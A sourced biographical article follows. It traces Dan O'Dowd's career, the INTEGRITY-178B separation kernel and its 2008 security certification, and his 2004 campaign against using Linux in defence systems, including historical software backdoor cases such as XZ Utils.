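# Dan O'Dowd: from Green Hills Software to the Dawn Project

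## Education, first jobs and the founding of Green Hills Software

Dan O'Dowd is an American software engineer who founded Green Hills Software in 1982 and still runs it. The company, based in Santa Barbara, California, sells operating systems and programming tools to makers of aircraft, weapons, cars and other machines. In 2021 O'Dowd founded the Dawn Project, an advocacy group he funds that campaigns to ban Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software.

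O'Dowd bases his authority in that campaign on his career. In *NYT Ad Claims FSD Beta Would Kill Millions If It Drove Every Car*, Mihalascu (2022) reported for the car-news site InsideEVs that the Dawn Project's website introduced him as "the world's leading expert" in software that never fails. Mihalascu also pointed to a commercial interest that O'Dowd had not mentioned when he announced a newspaper advertisement attacking FSD. Green Hills supplies software for the BMW iX, an electric car that competes with Tesla's Model X.

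Most of that work concerns embedded systems, which are computers built into machines such as aircraft or cars to control part of them. Engineers write the software on an ordinary computer, in a language such as C, and a compiler turns it into instructions that the embedded processor can run. A debugger lets them halt the running program at a chosen line and inspect its memory to find out why it went wrong. Many embedded systems also need a real-time operating system, which shares the processor among several tasks and guarantees that each finishes within a fixed time limit. A brake controller needs this guarantee because a fast average response time still allows some responses to be late.

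### Caltech and APh

O'Dowd learned to program on an IBM computer as a teenager in suburban Michigan, according to a Washington Post profile excerpted in The E-Sylum's *Dan O'Dowd Takes on Tesla* (2022). He started in mathematics at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In a 2017 *Alumni Profile* in ENGenious, the university's engineering magazine, he said he had liked his computer courses and knew that programming would guarantee him a job. Caltech had no computer science department until the year after he left, so he graduated in 1976 with an engineering degree focused on computing.

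In the same interview he described finding an old manila envelope marked "September 1976". It held his notes on one month of programming, recording every bug, the mistakes he made and how long each took to fix. "I was studying my own process even then," he said. *What I do is make computers safe for humanity*, Caltech's profile of him for an alumni award, gives the habit a central place as the origin of his approach to safe software. The story comes from O'Dowd himself, some forty years later. The method makes sense because a programmer who knows which mistakes he makes most often, and how long each takes to fix, can change how he works.

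His first job was at APh Technological Consulting in Pasadena, from 1976 to 1978. The Washington Post dates his first debugger to 1977. His official biography, in Green Hills Software's *Leading the Embedded World*, credits him with "some of the first embedded development tools for microprocessors" and says developers used them for Mattel's first handheld electronic games and its home video games.

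The evidence is stronger for the home video games than for the handheld games. According to hobbyDB's *APh Technological Consulting*, Mattel hired APh in 1976 to help design what became its Intellivision console, and APh wrote the console's system software, most of the development tools and all of the first games. Mark Lesser, a circuit designer at Rockwell until 1977, modified a calculator chip there for use in handheld games. His *career timeline* lists him as the sole programmer of Mattel's Auto Race, which he calls the earliest known handheld electronic game. O'Dowd's tools may have been used for the handheld games that followed it.

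### National Semiconductor and the NS32000

In 1978 O'Dowd joined National Semiconductor, a Silicon Valley chip maker, to design the architecture of a new 32-bit processor family, the NS32000. A processor's architecture is the set of instructions it accepts and the rules for how programs access its memory, which other engineers then implement in circuits. O'Dowd became manager of compiler and operating system development and stayed at the company until 1982.

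The official biography mentions no colleague in the design, but Mark Thorson (2011), in the newsgroup post *Re: Architecture / Instruction Set / Language co-design*, named two designers, Les Kohn and O'Dowd. Thorson recalled that they started with the instruction set of the VAX, a minicomputer that programmers admired at the time, and cut it down to what they considered the minimum. O'Dowd wrote a Pascal compiler alongside. Whenever the chip designers in Israel asked whether they could drop a feature, Kohn asked O'Dowd how that would affect the compiler. Four instructions were removed so late that they left blank stripes on the finished chip.

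A group of National's former managers gave a compatible but less enthusiastic account in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History Panel on the Development and Promotion of the National Semiconductor 32000 Microprocessor* (2008). Robert Freund, who ran the systems and software group, said the original architects had a Caltech and Pascal background, which fits O'Dowd. Freund called the design close to ideal for a software engineer, but he recalled that his compiler writers did not need many of the more elaborate features because simple instructions did the same work as efficiently. Customers also wanted C rather than Pascal, and the group had to make what he called a sharp turn.

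The processor failed commercially. Dick Sanquini, a National veteran who moderated the panel, described it as the first 32-bit general-purpose microprocessor family on the market, but conceded that it never became a major player. Early chips had serious faults. Giora Yaron, who managed the engineering from Tel Aviv, joked that his team used up the English alphabet labelling successive corrections and moved on to the Hebrew one. The newsgroup's moderator, in a note under Thorson's post, remembered the early chips as "so buggy as to be almost unusable". The panel blamed an attempt to build five chips at once with inadequate design tools, and a sales force used to selling simple components. It would be unfair to blame O'Dowd for the chips' faults.

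O'Dowd told ENGenious that in the late 1970s he "designed the microprocessor" in the camera of Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA probe that photographed Mars from orbit. NASA (1998) confirms that the camera's control system used a chip from the family he had worked on, a radiation-hardened version of National's 32C016 developed by Sandia National Laboratories. O'Dowd helped to define the processor's instruction set, while engineers at National and Sandia designed its circuits. He added that a Mars rover used the same chip to communicate with Earth. This is plausible, because NASA describes a relay link that sent data from the Martian surface through the camera's memory, but the claim about the rover rests on his word.

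### Compilers, MULTI and a debugger that runs backwards

O'Dowd started Green Hills Software in Pasadena in 1982. The company's own pages name only him as founder, while some reference accounts list a second founder, Carl Rosenberg. The available evidence does not settle the matter. In its thirtieth year, Green Hills Software (2012) said its executives had worked there for 10 to 27 years, so no executive except O'Dowd had been there from the start. This is consistent with either a single founder or a co-founder who had left or held no executive post.

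The Washington Post wrote that he set the company up to make operating systems, but according to the company's own chronology, it sold compilers first and had no operating system of its own for about fifteen years. In 1983 it released a compiler for the Motorola 68000, a widely used processor. According to Green Hills Software (2002), it built its reputation by bringing mainframe compiler techniques to microprocessors. These were optimizing compilers, which rearrange a program so that it gives the same results with less work. For example, if a loop calculates the same product a thousand times, the compiler can move the calculation in front of the loop so the program does it only once. In an embedded system, this can let a manufacturer use a slower, cheaper chip.

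Green Hills eventually sold compilers for several languages and more than a dozen processor families. Freund described how National had handled a similar task. A separate part of the compiler translates each language into a common intermediate form, the optimizer works on that form, and another part for each processor produces the final instructions. Supporting four languages and ten processors this way takes fourteen translating parts and one optimizer, instead of forty separate compilers.

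In the early 1990s the company added MULTI, an integrated development environment that lets engineers write, compile and debug code, and measure how long each part takes to run, in a single package. AT&T, Ford and Boeing were early customers. In 1993 Ford used Green Hills tools to develop the first 32-bit automotive control system based on the PowerPC processor, and Motorola used them to develop software for the Iridium communications satellites.

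TimeMachine, a debugger that can step backwards through a program, followed in 2003. If the software in an anti-lock brake unit crashes because a stored wheel speed has become impossible, the instruction that overwrote the value may have run a million steps earlier, in an unrelated part of the program. With an ordinary debugger, the engineer has to restart the program, guess where to halt it and hope that the fault happens again. TimeMachine reconstructs the processor's earlier states from a recording, so the engineer can start from the crash and step back to the moment when the value changed. Green Hills lists TimeMachine as the first debugger of its kind. The free GNU Debugger gained a comparable feature in 2009.

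A business of this sort earns its money from engineering teams, which pay for licences, support, training and consulting, and depends less directly on sales of the finished machines. When Green Hills introduced INTEGRITY, its real-time operating system, in 1997 or 1998 (the company has given both dates), it did not charge manufacturers a royalty on each device they shipped. Customers also tend to stay, because changing compilers changes the instructions the processor runs. A team that had already tested a brake controller, for example, would have to test it again. According to Green Hills Software (2008), many customers were still using the 1983 compiler for the 68000 25 years after its release.

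### Ownership and the car business

Green Hills grew without venture capital or acquisitions. By its own account, the private company had earned $300 million in net income on more than $1 billion in revenue over the thirty years to 2012. In February 2019 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, invested about $150 million for roughly 16 percent of Green Hills, according to the companies' announcement in EEJournal, *Cadence and Green Hills Software Announce Strategic Partnership to Accelerate Embedded System* (2019). That implies a value of about $940 million for Green Hills, which agrees with the Washington Post's "just shy of a billion dollars".

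The accounts differ on who received the money. The announcement called it an investment in Green Hills, but the Post reported that O'Dowd sold the stake. Cadence's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, joined the board. O'Dowd kept most of the company, which gave him the means to pay for his own campaign.

Cars have been part of Green Hills' business since the early 1990s. For much of that time, the company sold carmakers software development tools. Toyota, for instance, made them its development standard for engines, steering, anti-lock brakes and air bags. Engineers use these tools in the office, but the code the compiler produces runs in the car.

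Green Hills Software (2022) announced that several Tier 1 suppliers, the firms that sell finished components directly to carmakers, had used its products in the BMW iX. INTEGRITY runs beneath the digital instrument cluster, the head-up display, the driver-monitoring camera, and the surround-view and parking assistant. The suppliers wrote the software for these and other control units with MULTI and the company's compilers. Green Hills also designed and certified a safety architecture for them. Its customers in this case were the suppliers rather than BMW, and it said that all twelve of the largest Tier 1 firms used its technology.

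The company later offered carmakers similar products. For a range of NXP automotive processors, Green Hills Software (2024) listed the INTEGRITY operating system and a smaller real-time one for simpler chips, along with MULTI with TimeMachine and hypervisors, which let several operating systems share one processor. It described both operating systems as certified to ASIL D, the strictest of the car industry's four safety grades. According to a headline in Green Hills Software's *News Releases*, the supplier AISIN chose Green Hills in May 2026 for systems that use AI to monitor drivers.

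None of these products recognises pedestrians or decides when to change lanes, so Green Hills does not sell a rival to FSD, but it does sell to companies that might. With the software firm Apex.AI, it offers INTEGRITY as the base layer for other manufacturers' automated driving systems, as described in Automotive World's *Green Hills Software with Apex.AI offers production-focused safe and secure automated drive*. Tesla does not need that layer because it builds its own software on a customized version of the free operating system Linux.

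## The INTEGRITY operating system and its 2008 security certificate

O'Dowd told Caltech that his focus since graduating had been "how to write software that never fails and can't be hacked". His main evidence is Green Hills' real-time operating system, INTEGRITY, especially INTEGRITY-178B, the version for aircraft electronics. In September 2008, INTEGRITY-178B earned a US government security certificate that no operating system had held before.

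### How a separation kernel works

Running several programs on one aircraft computer saves weight and power, but a fault in one program can then damage the others. INTEGRITY-178B guards against this with a separation kernel, a small operating system core that lets programs affect each other only through permitted channels. The computer scientist John Rushby proposed the idea in 1981 as a way to isolate programs on a shared machine as if each had its own computer, with only known lines connecting them.

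Suppose one computer runs a flight control program, which moves the rudder and elevators, and a maintenance program, which records data for mechanics. The maintenance program needs flight data but must never disturb the controls. The National Security Agency (NSA) oversees evaluations of commercial security products through a programme called the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). NIAP's official evaluation report, *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), describes how an engineer sets up such a system. The engineer writes a configuration file that divides the system into partitions, here one for each program. The file assigns memory and other resources to each partition, sets when each may use the processor, and lists what information may pass between them. In this example, it would let the maintenance program read one block of flight data but not write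 to it.

When the computer starts, the kernel loads this file and sets the processor's memory protection to match. It then runs the two programs in turn. If the maintenance program gets stuck in an endless loop, its time runs out and the flight control program still starts on schedule. If a bug makes the maintenance program write outside its own memory, the hardware blocks the write and the kernel takes over.

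The rule for permitted access is short enough to write down. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, gave it in its original form. They had written the US government's requirements for separation kernels. If s is an active part of a program, r is a resource such as a block of memory, and m is either "read" or "write", then:

allowed(s, r, m) = (s, r, m) ∈ S2R **and** (partition of s, partition of r, m) ∈ P2P

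P2P is a table of permissions between whole partitions, and S2R is a longer table of permissions for individual program parts and resources. In the example, P2P lets the maintenance partition read from the flight control partition, and S2R narrows this to one recording task and one block of data. An inspector can confirm from the short P2P table alone that nothing in the maintenance partition can write to flight control, however complicated S2R becomes. The final requirements let a system's configuration leave out either table.

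A separation kernel keeps a fault in one program from spreading to others, but it does not correct the fault. If the flight control program calculates the wrong rudder angle, the rudder will move to that angle. If an engineer grants a permission by mistake, the kernel will allow the access.

### O'Dowd's method and its cost

Containment makes O'Dowd's development method affordable. In 2017 he told ENGenious that engineers should separate the critical code from the rest, reduce it to "the few percent that is critical" and get that part right, which could cost $1,000 a line. The remaining code can be allowed to fail because its failures are only annoying. Without separation, a bug in an entertainment program could corrupt the memory used by the brake software. The kernel is also critical, because a fault there could break the isolation of everything else.

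He gave more detail on a podcast. According to TWiT's summary, *How Dan O'Dowd Designs Software That "Never Fails"*, his team bans programming practices known to cause bugs, and several people review each component before release. Developers of safety-critical software commonly ban requesting extra memory while a program runs, for example, because the request may fail at a bad moment. The summary puts the cost at thousands of dollars a line, but TWiT produced it with AI and human review, so the $1,000 figure from the 2017 interview is safer to use.

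Suppose a car has 100 million lines of code, of which 10,000 are critical. At $1,000 a line, the critical part would cost $10 million, or $10 a car if the manufacturer sells a million cars. Treating all the code the same way would cost $100 billion, or $100,000 a car. The saving depends on how small the critical part is, and 10,000 lines is only 0.01 percent of the total. O'Dowd's own figure was a "few percent". At 2 percent, the critical part would be 2 million lines and cost $2 billion, or $2,000 a car. O'Dowd argued that a trillion-dollar industry could afford such work, which is easy to accept at $10 a car, but many manufacturers would object to spending $2,000.

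### From the B-1B to the Boeing 787

Aerospace companies were the natural first customers for such expensive software. O'Dowd said theirs was the only industry that really takes the trouble, because crashes kill hundreds of people. Green Hills Software (2009) dated the release of INTEGRITY to 1997 and named Boeing's B-1B bomber program as the first customer, which used it to run flight, navigation and weapons systems. This agrees with Caltech, which dates the B-1B work to the late 1990s. Some accounts of O'Dowd's career describe the bomber's maker as his company's first big customer. That can only be true of INTEGRITY, because Green Hills had sold compilers long before.

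Software for civil aircraft also had to satisfy regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, which used a guideline called DO-178B to judge whether developers had taken enough care. Its strictest grade, Level A, is for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Green Hills began working toward Level A approval in 1999, and the first customer system with INTEGRITY received it in 2002.

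DO-178B deals with accidental faults, so an approval under it does not establish that software can resist an attack. The developer has to show, for instance, that every requirement has a test and that the tests exercise all the code. A security evaluation also covers attackers who look for cases the tests missed. The two kinds of examination share some evidence. According to Green Hills Software (2005), the laboratory for its security evaluation had already assessed some of the material behind its DO-178B approvals.

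By 2011, the company's list of aircraft with INTEGRITY-178B included the F-22 and F-35 fighters, the B-2 bomber, the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787, where it ran in the flight control system (Green Hills Software, 2011). These lists are the company's own, and the 2009 version mixed aircraft already using the software with others still in design. A public record of the certificate, sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, supports the F-35 listing. It includes a July 2009 update for a processor card of the Joint Strike Fighter, the F-35's programme name.

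An aircraft on the list may also run other operating systems. Green Hills lists the Airbus A400M transport, for example, but the plane's loadmaster workstation runs PikeOS, from the German competitor SYSGO, according to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020).

O'Dowd's own role in creating INTEGRITY is less certain. Some biographies say he wrote the operating systems in these aircraft, and TWiT credited him with "decades spent engineering the backbone software for nuclear bombers". However, the company's technical spokesman on INTEGRITY was David Kleidermacher, who joined in 1991 to work on compilers and MULTI. He became responsible for INTEGRITY in 1998 and director of engineering in 2000, according to *David Kleidermacher*, his biography in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

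*An interview with Green Hills Software's CTO David Kleidermacher* (Schnakenburg, 2009) describes Kleidermacher as one of INTEGRITY's original developers. He said that O'Dowd had foreseen the growth of software in aircraft and decided to design INTEGRITY for safety and security from the first day. O'Dowd may well have written some of the code, but the evidence supports crediting him with conceiving INTEGRITY and setting its aims, and crediting Kleidermacher and a large team with much of the work of building it.

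### The 2008 evaluation

The Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. Its Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7 and measure how rigorously evaluators examined a product. A higher level does not mean the product has more security features.

Kleidermacher told Schnakenburg that the F-22 and F-35 programmes prompted the evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B, because these fighters exchange sensitive information over networks. The evaluation began in 2005, before the government had finished the Separation Kernel Protection Profile, which set the requirements and appeared in its final version in June 2007. SAIC, a commercial laboratory, completed its evaluation in April 2008, the NSA finished its own attacks on the product in August, and NIAP's validation report followed on 1 September. A Green Hills director told McHale (2008), in *Green Hills Software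 obtains EAL6+ operating system security certification*, that the process took more than three years and cost millions of dollars. Kleidermacher said that the government paid at least part of the bill.

SAIC's evaluators plugged the circuit card into a chassis, built the software from its source and ran all the developer's automated tests. Those tests covered every instruction and branch in the code, so the evaluators added few of their own. They concentrated on the configuration tools, where an engineer's mistake could undo the separation. NSA specialists with access to the source code then tried to break in. They concluded that the product could resist an attacker with "a high attack potential", the scheme's term for the most capable class of opponent.

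The evaluation also required a mathematical proof. Kleidermacher told McHale that Green Hills described the kernel in a formal language, as a set of states and the operations that change them. A theorem-proving program then checked, for every operation, that no information moved between two partitions without an explicit connection. In the earlier example, if the configuration permits no flow from the maintenance program to flight control, nothing the maintenance program does can change what the flight control program observes.

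This is much stronger than testing, which can only cover the cases that someone thought of. But the theorem is about the formal model, and it holds for the real code only as far as the code matches the model, so the requirements also included evidence of that match. ENGenious went too far when it called INTEGRITY "mathematically proven secure software", because the theorem was about separation in the kernel and did not cover every way a system can be insecure.

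Windows and Linux held EAL4+ certificates at the time. Evaluators at that level used less formal analysis, required no proof and tested against weaker attackers. But the products also differed greatly. The INTEGRITY-178B that SAIC examined had no file system, user logins or device drivers, all of which Windows and Linux include. A small kernel with few functions is far easier to prove correct than a general-purpose operating system. In its announcement, Green Hills Software (2008) quoted the Common Criteria's statement that EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line.

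The certificate gave INTEGRITY-178B's assurance level as "EAL6+, High Robustness". But NIAP wrote in its validation report that the product "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level", because the profile contained many requirements from outside the standard levels. The product did satisfy "High Robustness", a US government rating that combines the strength of the protection with confidence that it works. In 2009 a vice president at Wind River, a competing operating system maker, said that INTEGRITY-178B was not certified under EAL6+. Green Hills pointed to the certificate, and O'Dowd demanded an immediate retraction and apology.

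O'Dowd was right about the wording of the certificate, but his opponent's doubt had some basis. Levin and colleagues had deliberately not claimed an EAL for the profile, and they asked NIAP about the discrepancy. NIAP replied that the product's security documents met the intent of all the EAL6 requirements and some from EAL7. Levin and colleagues objected that nobody had published criteria for such a conversion. The High Robustness rating does not depend on this argument. The profile started from EAL6, added requirements from EAL7, such as testing at the source-code level, and then added others that the Common Criteria lacked.

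### What the certificate covered

NIAP certified one version of INTEGRITY-178B on one circuit card with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. Moving the software to other hardware required evaluating the changed parts again. By October 2009, Green Hills had reported five further certifications on other PowerPC processors. A newer version received another certificate in January 2011 after a second full evaluation.

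The 2008 certificate did not cover the general version of INTEGRITY, which suppliers use in cars such as the BMW iX. Kleidermacher said that customers often chose the general version because it used the same kernel technology as the certified one. They may have benefited from the shared design, but the evaluators had not examined the version they bought.

Even a system built on an evaluated kernel could be insecure. In its January 2009 *IA Guidance Executive Summary*, the NSA considered four ways of using such kernels to process data at several levels of secrecy. It gave detailed advice for three and said engineers would have to redesign the fourth, because no reasonable precautions could protect it well enough.

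The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011. Its *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cited difficulties with cost, complexity, scalability and keeping evaluations up to date on complex commodity platforms. The agency still considered separation kernels a sound design, as Aviation Today reported, but it would judge whole systems instead of certifying operating systems on their own. The 2008 certificate expired in July 2012 and is archived.

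In March 2026, Green Hills Software still described INTEGRITY-178B as the "first and only" operating system with this certification. It was the first, while Wind River repeatedly announced certifications that it had not delivered by 2009. But the withdrawal makes "only" less significant, because no competitor has been able to earn the same certificate since 2011.

SYSGO raised a more practical objection in 2020. Its spokesman told Aviation Today that, as far as the company knew, nobody had maintained the certificates since the withdrawal, so any flaws found later would remain in the certified versions. Richard Jaenicke, a marketing director at Green Hills, said this was "technically correct" but irrelevant. He said INTEGRITY-178B had no published vulnerabilities. Green Hills also gave customers newer versions, he said, with security evidence of the same standard, although even good evidence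 of this kind is not equivalent to a current public certificate.

### Vulnerabilities outside the kernel

In 2008 Green Hills advertised that INTEGRITY made possible control systems "that cannot be hacked", although NIAP had stated that it gave no endorsement or warranty. Vulnerabilities published since then show why this difference matters to a customer with a complete product.

In March 2019, public vulnerability databases listed flaws that researchers had found in INTEGRITY 5.0.4, a general version of the system. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes one in a remote login server (*CVE-2019-7713*, 2019) and another in a web server (*CVE-2019-7714*, 2019). Both programs came from another company, Interpeak. The web server set aside 60 bytes for a login header but did not check the header's length, so an attacker could overwrite adjacent memory by sending a longer one. Both flaws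 have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

Later that year the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned of flaws in Interpeak's network software, IPnet, that could let attackers run their own code remotely. Green Hills reported that IPnet had been a third-party add-on for INTEGRITY from 2003 to 2006, according to CISA's *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update D)*.

These flaws were not in the certified kernel, and the configuration NIAP certified in 2008 contained none of this network software. The company's newer network software, GHnet v2, also had vulnerabilities, inherited from code by the firm Treck. Green Hills Software's *GHnet v2 Product Security Advisory* argued that running this software in its own address space greatly limits the damage. Separation kernels are designed to provide this isolation, and the argument is sound within limits. An attacker who takes over the network program still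 cannot write to the brake program's memory, but can send false messages through any channel the configuration permits. A customer whose device accepts those messages has been hacked even though the kernel worked correctly.

Two programs without a permitted channel can sometimes still communicate indirectly, for example if one varies how long it uses the processor and the other measures the delay. NIAP found that INTEGRITY-178B could eliminate most of these covert channels and slow the rest to any desired rate, though this would reduce performance. Customers who needed exact limits would have to analyse their own configuration, using further information from Green Hills.

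Separation also depends on the hardware. In 2008 NIAP wrote that the circuit card's security did not depend on other devices connected to it. *Green Hills Software IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011), NIAP's second report, covered the same model of card but warned that customers might have to trust some of those devices. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that became public in 2018, can expose protected data even if the operating system has no errors. Green Hills Software advised that a product was safe from them if, for instance, attackers could not run their own code on it or its processor lacked the flaws.

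As of 2020, Green Hills knew of no published flaw in INTEGRITY-178B itself. This is a good record for software in such demanding use, although few outsiders can inspect it, whereas anyone can study Linux. According to TWiT, O'Dowd has also said that nobody has breached INTEGRITY despite open challenges to hackers. The NSA's attempt is better evidence because its specialists had the source code. They tested a small kernel in a fixed configuration, and for that kernel O'Dowd's claim is close to true.

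## Warnings about Linux in weapons and about connected cars, 2004 to 2017

O'Dowd began his first public campaign in 2004, four years before INTEGRITY-178B received its security certificate. He wanted the US military to stop putting Linux into its most important systems. Linux is open source, so anyone may read its code and propose changes, which maintainers then accept or reject.

### The speech and the white papers

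On 8 April 2004 O'Dowd spoke to the Net-Centric Operations Industry Forum, a defence industry meeting in McLean, Virginia. He named three programmes that had selected Linux, according to Green Hills Software's *Using Linux Software in Defense Systems Violates Every Principle of Security* (2004). They were the Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned network of vehicles, drones and sensors; the Joint Tactical Radio System; and the Global Information Grid, which was to link all future military systems. He warned that a single back door, or hidden way in, could bring down the defences that relied on these programmes.

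O'Dowd said that Linux was spreading because engineers could download it without a purchase or a licence agreement, and so avoid the usual security checks. He cited a two-week survey by the research organisation Mitre, which found 251 deployments of Linux and other open source software in the Defense Department. That figure covered every kind of use. In May he acknowledged that only a few defence systems used Linux so far, and argued that this was the reason to act quickly.

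Five white papers followed, one a week from 19 April to 17 May. O'Dowd used them to answer his critics and to add objections, for instance that Linux would cost the military more than it expected because nobody offered the decades of support that weapons need. But the campaign's two main arguments were that an open process lets foreign agents insert hostile code and that nobody had evaluated Linux to the level such systems require.

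### Could a spy add code to Linux?

O'Dowd argued that foreign intelligence agencies and terrorists could use fake identities to contribute code that would end up in weapons. He also objected to developers in Russia and China, and pointed out that MontaVista, a Linux supplier, had development centres in Moscow and Beijing.

Linux suppliers replied that reviewers would catch hostile code. In InformationWeek's *National Security Experts Voice Concerns Over Operating Systems* (2004), Bill Weinberg of MontaVista said contributions "aren't like a message in a bottle". Others in the industry said scrutiny by thousands of people made it almost impossible to slip such code in.

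O'Dowd answered in the second white paper that people found hundreds of Linux bugs every year that attackers could exploit, and that many of them had been in the code for years (Green Hills Software, 2004). If reviewers overlook accidental bugs for that long, he argued, they will probably overlook some that a professional has hidden on purpose. Eugene Spafford, a computer security professor at Purdue University, similarly told InformationWeek that reviewers could miss a subtle flaw because they might lack the training or motivation to look for the right problems.

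O'Dowd's favourite example was weaker. Ken Thompson, the original developer of the Unix operating system, revealed in 1984 that he had altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The compiler also added this behaviour to every new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the hostile lines from the source code and the compiler would still produce infected versions of both programs, so reading the source would not reveal the change.

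Thompson's attack does show that reading source code is not enough, but he was a trusted insider and the compiler was not open source. Eric Raymond, an open source advocate, raised this objection in a reply that Searls printed in *Insecurity Threat*. He wrote that nothing stops a programmer at a closed-source company from doing the same, and that a spy would run less risk by bribing one. Neil Henderson of Mentor Graphics, another supplier of embedded software, asked what would stop a Green Hills employee from putting a back door into the compilers the company sold to the military. The question was fair, since Thompson had used a compiler for his attack.

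O'Dowd's Cold War example has the same problem. In the fifth white paper, which Green Hills Software (2004) announced on 17 May, he said that the CIA had planted hostile code in software the Soviet Union acquired from the West, and that the code had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline. Cynthia Irvine, an information warfare expert at the Naval Postgraduate School, cited the same case to Murray (2004). If the story is true, governments do sabotage software. But the sabotaged software came from a foreign supplier, and the openness of its code played no part.

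Twenty years after the speech, someone carried out almost exactly the attack O'Dowd had described. The target was XZ Utils, a free data compression library that many Linux systems include. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it since 2009. According to The Intercept (2024), a user called Jia Tan had contributed since at least late 2021 and won the developers' trust. Meanwhile, other accounts pressed Collin to hand over control. Schneier, in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, wrote that all the names were false and that the pressure succeeded in early 2023. Tan then disabled systems that might have exposed the plan, and in early 2024 added a back door that could have let an attacker take over a computer.

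The suppliers had been wrong to call such an attack almost impossible, and O'Dowd had foreseen the method, including the false identities. The library depended on one man, so the attackers did not have to get past thousands of reviewers. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the back door before it could do widespread damage. The Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software* notes that because the code was public, Freund could analyse it himself and others could then trace everything Tan had done.

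The xz case does not establish that closed software is safer. In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) wrote that the attack was very probably the work of a state. He believed similar operations had succeeded before, and he did not limit this to open source. He compared the attack with SolarWinds, in which attackers hid a back door in a company's closed-source network software. O'Dowd appears to have made no public comment on xz.

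### The missing evaluation

O'Dowd said that an evaluation at EAL 7, the top level of the Common Criteria, would stop even a saboteur on the development team, because it required mathematical proof that nobody had compromised the software. His first argument therefore depended on his second, because if spies can join any company, a closed system is safer than an open one only if someone has checked it more thoroughly.

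In April 2004, Green Hills Software (2004) put Linux at EAL 2 and Windows at EAL 4. INTEGRITY had Level A approval under DO-178B, the aviation safety guideline, but Linux did not. O'Dowd asked why soldiers should accept less reliable software than airline passengers.

Independent experts largely supported him on this point. Irvine said critical systems needed operating systems whose developers could show that they contained no hostile code, and that nobody could do this for Linux. Spafford said he would be "scared to death" to be near a power plant or military aircraft that used a general-purpose operating system for its most critical controls. He objected to all such systems, including Windows and Solaris, a commercial version of Unix, rather than to open source as such, but he also complained that Linux contained many parts of unknown origin. He thought developers were choosing operating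 systems for their price and familiarity.

The most detailed reply came from Victor Yodaiken, whose company FSMLabs sold a real-time system that ran Linux. In *Thoughts on secure operating systems*, Yodaiken (2004) pointed out that no operating system was known to have reached EAL 7, and that Green Hills was attempting only EAL 6. He added that an evaluation can only show that a product meets its written specification. A proof that the Titanic could not sink in the Caribbean, he wrote, would be no comfort among North Atlantic icebergs. According to Yodaiken, the specification for INTEGRITY contained no real-time requirements, so an attacker who flooded the system with messages might delay an urgent task without violating any requirement the evaluators had checked.

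Yodaiken also argued that a certified system could make a power plant less safe. If it came without device drivers or a mathematics library, the plant's engineers would have to write their own, and its high price might leave less money for testing. This is a reasonable objection to choosing an operating system by its certificate alone, but it does not show that Linux was good enough for the control system.

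O'Dowd was right about the evaluation levels, and he had identified a real difference between the two kinds of system. But when he presented INTEGRITY in May 2004 as an operating system that "can be proven secure" by methods like EAL 7, its security evaluation had not yet begun. The 2008 certificate was for a lower level, EAL6+.

Some critics, including a security writer who signed as security curmudgeon (2004) in *On the Other hand*, told O'Dowd to examine Linux himself, since the code was public. He had already addressed this idea in his third white paper, where he estimated that a thorough security evaluation would cost more than $1,000 a line, or billions of dollars for Linux (Green Hills Software, 2004). A contractor could save money by removing the parts that a particular weapon did not need, but at that rate evaluating even 200,000 remaining lines would cost $200 million.

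In the same paper, O'Dowd wrongly said that the Linux licence required defence contractors to publish the operating system's source code for any critical system that used it, and he compared this to publishing the wiring diagrams of military bases. The Defense Department corrected a very similar belief in 2009. Wennergren (2009), in *Clarifying Guidance Regarding Open Source Software (OSS)*, explained that many open source licences let users modify a program internally without releasing anything. If the government gave a modified version to someone outside, a licence like that of Linux would require it to give that recipient the source code, which is a much narrower duty than publishing it.

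The department also rejected his general conclusion. Wennergren, its acting chief information officer, wrote that it already used many open source programs, including in classified environments, and that broad public review helped find defects that a small team might miss. Officials were to choose whichever software best met their needs. This did not settle whether Linux was suitable for a flight control system, the question that had worried Spafford and Irvine.

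Later guidance moved further from O'Dowd's position on procurement but closer to his view of the threat. Sherman (2022), in *Software Development and Open Source Software*, told the department to prefer existing government or open source software to buying proprietary products. He warned that refusing open source software solely because it was open might conflict with procurement law. But the first danger he listed was that outside code could give adversaries a path into critical systems. Instead of banning open source software, he told managers to find out who contributed to a project, consider whether foreign governments could influence it, and test updates for new weaknesses.

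### Green Hills' interest and the dispute with Wind River

Green Hills sold INTEGRITY to the same defence contractors that were considering Linux, and O'Dowd recommended it by name throughout the campaign. Executives at other companies accused him of spreading fear to sell his own product. His commercial interest was obvious, but he also told reporters that two competing products, LynxOS-178 from LynuxWorks and VxWorks AE653 from Wind River, were secure.

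He had first attacked Linux on commercial grounds. In January 2004 he predicted in the trade newspaper EE Times that the market for embedded Linux tools would die. According to LinuxDevices' *GHS CEO predicts death of embedded Linux tools market*, he argued that good tools need a well-defined target, while Linux existed in too many versions. Green Hills was selling such tools, and had announced Linux support for MULTI the year before.

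In November 2004 the company went further with its "Padded Cell" technology, which runs Linux as an ordinary program on top of INTEGRITY. Kingman (2004), in *GHS swallows bitter Linux pill*, treated this as a retreat. Technically it was consistent with O'Dowd's views, because INTEGRITY would keep faulty or hostile code in Linux from interfering with critical programs. According to Green Hills, Boeing was already using it in several military applications. But in April O'Dowd had said that the open source process should rule Linux out of all defence applications, and by November he was offering the military a way to use Linux if it also bought INTEGRITY.

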